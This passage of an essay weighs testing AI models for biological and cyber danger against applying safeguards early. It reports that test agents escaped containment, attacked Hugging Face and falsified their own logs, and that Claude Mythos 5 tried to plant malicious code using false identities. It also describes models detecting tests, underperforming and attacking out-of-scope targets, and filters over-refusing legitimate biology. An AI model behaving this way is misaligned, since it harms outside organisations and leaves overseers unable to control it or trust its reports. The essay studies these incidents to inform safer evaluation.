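Anthropic had a reason to stress how hard the old thresholds were to apply, because it was explaining why it had rewritten its policy. But METR's essay gives much the same account of the evidence. Low benchmark scores used to clearly rule out the risk, but models now score too high for that. Large trials could replace benchmarks, but a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

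The Active Site trial shows how long it can take to measure the risk with a trial. Four people worked on it for more than a year. Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication, and companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The best available explanation of how mid-2025 chatbots failed novices is a reanalysis that Rodriguez and colleagues published in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session, when those chatbots were already obsolete.

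A late result can't characterise the model that a company wants to release this month, but it is still useful. The trial established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later researchers can reuse that baseline. Some people also lowered their estimates of the risk.

The phage laboratory has less trouble measuring the risk in time, because its model won't change during the assessment. Even if the assessment took six months, its findings would still apply to the same weights, but they would cover only the users and general-purpose agents that existed when testing began. If next year's agents can operate a genome model for someone who couldn't operate it alone, the laboratory will have to redo the exposure assessment.

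### Cybersecurity, where tests are fast

Hacking ability is easier to test than biological ability because the harm takes place on computers. Testers can build a realistic target, let the model attack it and see at once whether the attack worked, without needing volunteers or growing cells. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an AI model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and act directly on a system, whereas a biological design does nothing until somebody carries it out. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous ability in biology to appear as a gradual increase in uplift rather than at one clear line.

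The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks for them to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

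OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that result, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI saw this as part of a trend in which hacking ability emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't skip the test just because it never trained its model to attack anything. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then beat a second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower.

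AISI meanwhile spent five months building a more difficult range, Zero Energy. It is a hardened company network, designed with the security firm SpecterOps and reviewed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that nobody deliberately planted a way into Zero Energy.

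| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
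| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two Astra models solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time AISI tested them on it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, and its predecessor took 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

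AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These limits don't explain the change, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

In April, AISI could say that Mythos Preview was capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks, but that nobody knew whether it could attack well-defended ones. This characterisation was careful, but anyone who used it to judge the best models seven months later, in November, would have been badly wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a "rapid advance" since April. A rule that risk must be characterised first therefore has to specify how long a characterisation remains valid, which in cybersecurity may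 be a few months.

AISI did, however, test GPT-6.2 Astra in time, from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had written only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Within months, AISI had strong evidence that both Astra models were at that level. In biology, nobody has yet gone from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer about a frontier model.

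Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial. In cybersecurity, building the range is the slow and expensive part. A range that models solve every time can also no longer be used to compare them, so AISI may soon have the same problem that biologists have with their quick tests. Other evaluators still have tests that models can't fully solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

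### Results as lower bounds

OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. Users find better ways to prompt a model, and programmers build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks. Attackers also have more time than the few weeks the testers had, because they can keep trying for as long as the model is in use.

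A test's result also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI scored The Last Ones by grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones and recording how far a model got as it used more computing. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Its three successes in ten attempts therefore measured what it could do within the limit, and an attacker who paid for more tokens might have done better with the same model.

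Safeguards can lower a model's benchmark score without lowering its ability. SecureBio combines several biology benchmarks into one index, and some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse the dangerous questions. An outsider who saw only the scores might think the newer models knew less. Testers who want to measure ability need a version without the refusals, which only the developer can provide unless the weights are public.

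Some models may also detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might look safer than it is because it behaves more cautiously during a test than it would with a customer, or because it performs below its ability. This problem mainly concerns general-purpose models. The phage laboratory has more reason to worry about what its genome model could do after somebody trains it further.

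These sources of error make quick tests less reliable for ruling out danger, the one thing they did well, because a low score rules out a danger only if the model couldn't have done much better. Developers can allow for this by setting the alert threshold well below the level that worries them, and OpenAI says it uses safety margins. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, which enlarges the zone of ambiguity.

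### The case for paying for better measurement

Supporters of assess-first can reply that weak measurement is a reason to fund better measurement. If researchers can't tell whether a model is dangerous, restricting it won't teach them much, and the restriction may be aimed at the wrong thing. The sums are small. METR's essay puts the cost of the Active Site trial close to that of leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost an estimated $2.9 million. In the last section's invented example, a perfect assessment was worth 57 units of loss to the phage laboratory. If each unit is a million dollars, a trial costing $1.9 million could be far from perfect and still be worth paying for.

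Cybersecurity supports the reply. AISI had the staff and money to build harder ranges, and could give a much firmer answer in November than in April. METR's essay says the main shortage in biology is skilled people, especially those who can organise such a large experiment. It proposes that companies pool their money for a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is easy, and the organisers could recruit participants continuously as new models appear.

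SecureBio's proposals for the US government include standard tests, so that scores from different models can be compared, and independent evaluation of any model the government buys or deploys. Developers who submit their models and fix the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. These measures would address the complaint that companies currently decide who may test their models and how.

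More money would shorten the delay but not remove it. If trials began every six months and each took as long to publish as Active Site's did, the latest result would describe models between about eight and fourteen months old. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, concludes that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests on the models themselves. Whatever the budget, only an actual attack would provide direct evidence about the last step, from success in a laboratory to an attack.

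METR's proposal also assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, so it excludes releases that nobody can roll back, such as published model weights. People who plan to publish weights therefore have the strongest reason to wait for a trial, but a group like the phage laboratory is the least able to pay for one.

The essay also does not recommend delaying safeguards until the trial results are available. It estimates that recent filters for biological and chemical weapons took teams of engineers months to develop, and expects that using such filters early would help developers make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

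## Can the assessment itself do harm?

In the decision model, the phage laboratory's assessment was free and harmed nobody. Real tests for dangerous abilities are riskier, because assessors often switch off an AI model's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. During such a test, a model whose danger is unknown has fewer safeguards than the version customers use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests.

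### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what followed in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

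OpenAI meant to isolate each agent, but this protection failed because the agents shared an internal system for installing software, and that system didn't keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents were trying to get around a check on their methods, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

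The result was a several-day hack of a company that had no part in the test. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records.

The incident also damaged the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. AISI reported the same month that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. So even someone who cares only about accurate characterisation has reason to want tests that agents can't tamper with.

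### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that began with a routine comparison of an old cyber range and a new one. It covers 122 runs by seven models. In each run, a model had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters but left the agents with internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored live.

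Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Almost all came from Claude Mythos 5, which went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

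AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on alert people rather than on any technical barrier. Assessors probably can't apply the rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

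AISI says it allowed the open internet connection because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its containment was therefore based on a characterisation of the previous generation's risk. The test that went wrong was the one that would have shown this characterisation was out of date.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring and review how it designs tests before resuming them. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could restart. By then the pause had lasted about two months, a long time in a field where a characterisation can go out of date within a few months.

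Specialists disagree about how badly AISI erred. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, described the experiment to Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice", although he had reservations about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had internet access by accident, and AISI provided internet access on purpose. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring in all of these cases, and "you just don't test without monitoring".

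### Testing the sandbox

Anthropic's own cases show that such a mistake can go unnoticed for months. Its staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. They missed a fourth, from January, which came to light only in August. In all four, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built the test and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

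Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused cyber tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and now asks every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to accept certain conditions. By default, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. Testers must check that the isolation holds and that the task is solvable, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and run a live monitor that can end the exercise.

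One of the conditions is that, before the real evaluation, testers should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox because the attempt is itself dangerous. Testers could check the second sandbox inside a third, but at some point they have to trust an outer barrier that nobody has tested against this model, and that barrier must be in place before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

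The decision model can take account of a risky test. With a 5% chance that the phage model was dangerous, a perfect assessment was worth 57 units of avoided loss. Suppose now that testing a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of causing an incident that does 10,000 units of damage. The expected harm of the test is

0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 100,

which is more than the assessment is worth, so the laboratory would do better not to test at all. If containment costs 5 units and prevents nine tenths of the harm, the expected harm falls to 10 and the assessment is worth 57 − 10 − 5 = 42. The laboratory can't wait for the result before buying the containment, because by then the incident has either happened or not.

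A model may need containment even before it is tested. Risks now emerge during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). After the incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them.

### What a biological test can create

The danger in testing a genome model comes from what the assessors might learn or make. Biosecurity specialists use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm, and a thorough assessment of the phage model could produce a lot of it. To find out whether the model can design a more contagious human virus, the assessors would have to ask it for designs and rank them by how likely they are to work. The resulting file would be more useful to an attacker than the model alone. Even a published summary could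 reveal which of a thousand biological models is worth misusing.

Fine-tuning tests have the same problem. To find out whether someone could adapt the phage laboratory's model to human viruses, assessors have to train it further on the genomes of those viruses. If this works, the assessors have made the model they were worried about, and must guard it or delete it.

Physical experiments are riskier still, because the one that would convince Walsh and Gronvall's virologists involves making a new pathogen. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as the gene-carrying virus in Active Site's trial.

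Hanke and colleagues describe a case in which laboratory testing changed the estimate of the danger. Researchers used biological AI models to redesign proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders would miss them. The redesigned proteins looked functional on the computer but weren't active enough in the laboratory, so the computer results alone would have overstated the danger. Those results were still enough to show that the screening software needed a patch, which its developers could supply without anyone making a working toxin.

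But stand-ins weaken the inference, because it isn't clear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. If the phage model designs excellent phages, that proves little about its ability with influenza, which infects very different cells. If it fails on a harmless relative of a dangerous virus, the cause might be a gap in the training data for that relative. Stand-ins work better in cybersecurity, because a copy of a company's network can behave almost exactly like the original. A stand-in for a pathogen has to differ from the real one in its ability to cause disease, which is the property that matters most.

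Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing models before training, which avoids the hazard because reviewers can estimate the risk without building anything. They modelled this on the oversight of dangerous laboratory research, where institutions and funders examine a proposal before the experiment starts. So biologists already accept that an experiment meant to discover a risk may need controls before it begins. However, the reviewers have only a forecast, which is unlikely to satisfy someone who demands a demonstrated risk.

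### Does sealed testing solve the problem?

Supporters of assess-first can reply that these incidents resulted from careless containment, and that assessment is harmless if testers seal the environment properly. On this view, assessment should still come before safeguards.

There is decent evidence that sealing off the test environment works. None of the agents in AISI's July test tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations run inside its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach, although models had exploited some misconfigurations. AISI also found a safer way to study the behaviour that had caused its incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with the cyber filters off while other language models simulated everything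 it interacted with, so no action could reach a real target. The simulations were still useful. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

However, sealed sandboxes can fail. OpenAI's models escaped one through a previously unknown vulnerability. Information can also leak in. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, and despite countermeasures the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

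Sealing also makes some results harder to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An assessor therefore can't dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model's reasoning describes the target as fake. The researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. That is sensible, but it leaves open how often the model would attack outside a test.

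Even a perfectly sealed test counts against the strongest form of assess-first, which holds that no safeguard should be applied until risk has been characterised. The test needs isolation, a monitor and someone with the authority to stop it before it produces any results. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so containment is required regardless of measured risk. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers go further, because the company restricts who may use a model without its cyber filters, and on what terms, before anyone has characterised the model's risk.

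The concession is narrow. A sandbox restricts a few testers for a few weeks and places no burden on ordinary researchers, so it does not support a permanent vetting scheme for users. The weak version of assess-first, which requires strong evidence only for burdensome or lasting measures, easily allows it. Containment also requires some thought beforehand about what could go wrong. In November, Australia's cyber security authorities advised testers, in *Securing AI testing environments*, not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and to work out how agents might misuse their tools, permissions and network access. Working this out is threat modelling, so Rivera's point that a safeguard needs a target also applies to sandboxes.

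For the phage laboratory, containment would mean a closed server, a short list of people who may see the designs, and an agreement before the test on who will delete any retrained weights. The laboratory could also limit its physical experiments to phages. A university group could do all this, perhaps with help from its biosafety office, as long as the weights are still private. Once they are public, anyone can run the same tests without containment.

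## What do early safeguards cost, and do they work?

A safeguard on a released model, unlike a sandbox, affects everyone who uses the model. In the decision model, the phage laboratory's safeguard prevented 60% of the harm and cost 2 units a month. Those numbers were made up, and people who disagree about whether to characterise risk first often disagree about the real ones. Supporters of waiting tend to think that early safeguards have high costs and are badly aimed, while their opponents think the costs are low and the safeguards useful. The evidence varies considerably by type of safeguard.

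### Filters on requests and answers

The filters on hosted chatbots are mostly classifiers, smaller AI models that read what a user asks and what the chatbot answers, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built the classifiers it switched on with Claude Opus 4. Staff first wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into three kinds: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and related to the threat but possibly acceptable. They used it to generate artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on those conversations.

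Anthropic's threat model focused on people with basic technical training who would need the model's help repeatedly over a long project. Anthropic therefore designed the classifiers to stop anyone from reliably extracting a lot of dangerous detail. The classifiers often also withhold single well-known facts, such as the formula for sarin, although Anthropic didn't design them to do so.

Anthropic called false positives, where a classifier blocks a harmless request, "inevitable" and described the extra computing as "moderate", but gave no figure for either. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the research version of the classifiers, reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

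*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, also from Anthropic, that needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the older design. A very simple detector reads the chatbot's internal signals as it answers and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

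The new system also seems harder to defeat. Hired attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. In 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that worked on most of the questions, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. But one success is too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would make the new system worse than the old one.

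An overall flag rate of 0.05% can still place a heavy burden on biologists, because they send only a small share of the traffic. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from someone studying pathogens or toxins. If a classifier blocked half of those requests and nothing else, its overall flag rate would be 0.05%.

### How much legitimate biology gets blocked

SecureBio's *BioTIER* tests refusals in biology directly, using 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer. The second group includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as virology and biosafety, so a low score on it doesn't mean that a model refuses ordinary school biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the test on models after their release.

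| Model | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% | SecureBio |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | *BioTIER* |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | Roughly 96% or more | *BioTIER* |
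| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% | Reflection |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Close to 100% | *BioTIER* |

The strictest models block many harmless requests, but changes in two models show that this trade-off can be reduced. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for hazardous requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless ones barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5's score on harmless requests rose 19 points within a week, and it still refused almost as many hazardous ones as before. At least some of the over-blocking was therefore due to how the models were tuned.

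The clearest example of an early safeguard that was too broad is the one on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, with advice from experts, to describe harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

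Rivera's objection that a safeguard needs a defined target applies here, but in a weaker form. Anthropic could block nearly all biology requests with hardly any threat model, but it needed a more precise one to stop blocking patients who wanted their laboratory results explained. Because the target was vague, the safeguard imposed a heavy burden, mostly on harmless users. Even so, Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, which would have denied it to everyone, including programmers.

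### What a filter catches

A classifier that blocks more requests doesn't necessarily block the right ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 16 combinations with the software that runs them as agents. The test included 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine request was for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which a researcher might want when developing an antivenom. One hazardous request was for help producing an unnamed protein, and only analysis of the attached file would reveal that it was a toxin.

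The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters before the model examined the data, and the pattern suggests that the filters reacted to alarming words. The researchers work largely for companies that sell AI tools to biologists, so they have an interest in looser filters. They also say that some developers might reasonably refuse a few of the routine tasks. These two points don't explain why the filters missed so many concealed toxins.

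The requests for dangerous information in *BioTIER* are fairly open, whereas Wintermute and colleagues hid the danger in theirs. Current classifiers look far better on *BioTIER*, so they are better suited to stopping a novice who asks plainly for help than a trained virologist who disguises the request. Anthropic itself says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

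A classifier's benefit also depends on what a blocked user does next. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a way to remove human DNA from patients' samples before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the other models answered. A molecular biologist graded the best open-weight answers at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5, and one of those open-weight answers cost five cents. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a user describes being refused by one model and then designing parts of a vaccine with DeepSeek. The user asks whether the refusal reduced any risk or only sent them elsewhere.

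These are complaints from individuals, so they can't establish how often such refusals happen. But *BioTIER* also found, on a larger scale, that a user refused by one model can turn to another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous requests. The test didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and an older model's help may be much less useful than the latest model's. A filter therefore does the most good on a model whose abilities nobody can get elsewhere, which is how Anthropic describes Fable 5.

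Blocked requests are also poor evidence of prevented harm because the intent behind them may be unknown. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that Anthropic doesn't know whether the people it cut off in 2026 were trying to develop a weapon. *RefusalBench* (2026), another test of refusals, treats it as an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful misuse or mainly impede research.

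Programmers face similar trouble. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an update was expected to cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models had already told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

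The phage laboratory couldn't do what Anthropic did in the month before Fable 5's launch, when the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. But the laboratory could run a simple check on its hosted model's designs and hold back any that closely resembled a human virus. Phage researchers would rarely trigger this check, because they don't want human viruses.

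### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Data filtering instead keeps dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch with and without documents on dual-use biology. They searched the training text for suspicious terms. In one version they removed every document that contained enough of these terms, and in another they used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents that were harmless.

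Filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The safeguard also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than other built-in safeguards could. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

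Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested whether data filtering also works for biological models. They trained protein models of five sizes, leaving out viral proteins to varying degrees. One test was to predict how mutations change a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99% of it on other proteins. Filtering became more effective as the models grew and barely affected other work on proteins.

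However, the researchers restored nearly all the lost ability by training the filtered models further on the missing kind of data, which cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. They estimate that anyone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. So filtering is hard to undo only compared with other safeguards on open weights. It may still stop people who lack the skill to retrain a model, and it should hold much better on a hosted model that users can't retrain.

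Data filtering needs a clearer target than a classifier does, because a developer who removes the wrong data has to train the model further to correct the mistake. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess.

In the protein experiments, removing all viral proteins worsened the largest model's predictions mainly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. A developer who had removed the proteins out of concern about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this measure, and wouldn't have known without testing.

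A rough target can be enough to limit how much a safeguard hinders legitimate research. In a medium-sized model, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8% of the training data. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data, had nearly two thirds as much effect on viral proteins. The phage laboratory could have left out human viruses and kept every phage. It would have needed to decide that human viruses were the concern, but not to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse them.

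All these measurements concern what models can predict. Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody has yet established how lower scores translate into lower biological risk. In the decision model, *e*, the share of harm that a safeguard prevents, therefore remains a guess for data filters too.

### Checking who the user is

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request, and a filter that checks only the request has to treat them alike. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that identity checks could reduce both refusals of legitimate researchers and help given to attackers, since a developer could answer such requests from verified scientists and refuse them from everyone else. Anthropic uses checks to exempt vetted organisations from some of its classifiers.

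Feldman and colleagues propose that scientists apply for access to hosted biological models through a university, company or research institute, which would confirm their identity and vouch for the project. They call the burden minimal, because researchers already need approval for grants and laboratory work, and most would apply only once. But they have not tested the scheme, so both the small burden and the benefit are predictions. A malicious scientist with a real post could still pass the checks, so they also propose monitoring what people do once they have access.

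Restricting access would burden some researchers more than others. A developer deciding whether to trust an institution might look for a biosafety committee, regulated government research funding or an existing relationship. Large American universities usually have all of these. A university in a poorer country may have none, even if its scientists study the infections that kill people nearby. Feldman and colleagues would let established institutions sponsor outsiders, and suggest that a commercial service might vouch for small firms for a fee. But a sponsor would risk its reputation if an outsider misused the model, so it has a reason to refuse people it doesn't know.

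One proposal is that developers could treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unwise, because a capable scientist might look suspicious merely for having few foreign contacts. Developers could avoid some of this by accepting evidence that doesn't depend on wealth, such as publications or a letter from a national health laboratory.

Checks also cause trouble when they interrupt a job. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user recalls leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight before a deadline. It stopped partway with a notice that eligible researchers could apply for special access.

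Identity checks only work if the developer hosts the model, so academic developers must also pay for hosting. If universities vouched for their own staff, the phage laboratory would avoid most of the vetting that worried Rivera, but it would still have to pay for the server. Checking its forty known collaborators would take almost no work, but if hundreds of strangers applied, the checks would take much more, and the laboratory would need to know whom it was trying to keep out.

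### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers compare customers' orders with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. Wheeler (2025) warned in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* that AI would probably let people design harmful sequences too unlike historical hazards for these comparisons to detect.

The 2025 experiment with redesigned proteins, which Hanke and colleagues describe, narrowed this general worry to a specific flaw that developers could patch. According to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, screening caught 97% of threats after the patch.

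In this case, characterising the risk improved the safeguard. The researchers identified a method of attack and measured how often it evaded screening, and the developers designed the patch to counter it. The patch probably put little burden on ordinary customers, although a more sensitive search may delay some harmless orders. But suppliers had been screening orders long before the experiment. If they had waited for someone to characterise the risk from AI-designed proteins, there would have been no software to test or patch, and they would have let through ordinary dangerous sequences in the meantime.

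A 97% detection rate also means that 3% of disguised designs pass. If each design's chance of passing were independent, someone who ordered 23 of them would have an even chance of getting at least one through. But the supplier would by then have seen about 22 suspicious orders, which is a strong reason to investigate the customer. A design that passes also may not work, as the laboratory tests of the redesigned proteins showed. Screening sequences is therefore much more useful when suppliers also check customers and share their suspicions, so that nobody can spread orders across several companies unnoticed.

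### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Nobody can directly measure how much these safeguards reduce the chance of an epidemic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Both groups also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities and if various safeguards were in place.

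The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the baseline yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts thought safeguards could bring the risk nearly back to the baseline, even with such models in use.

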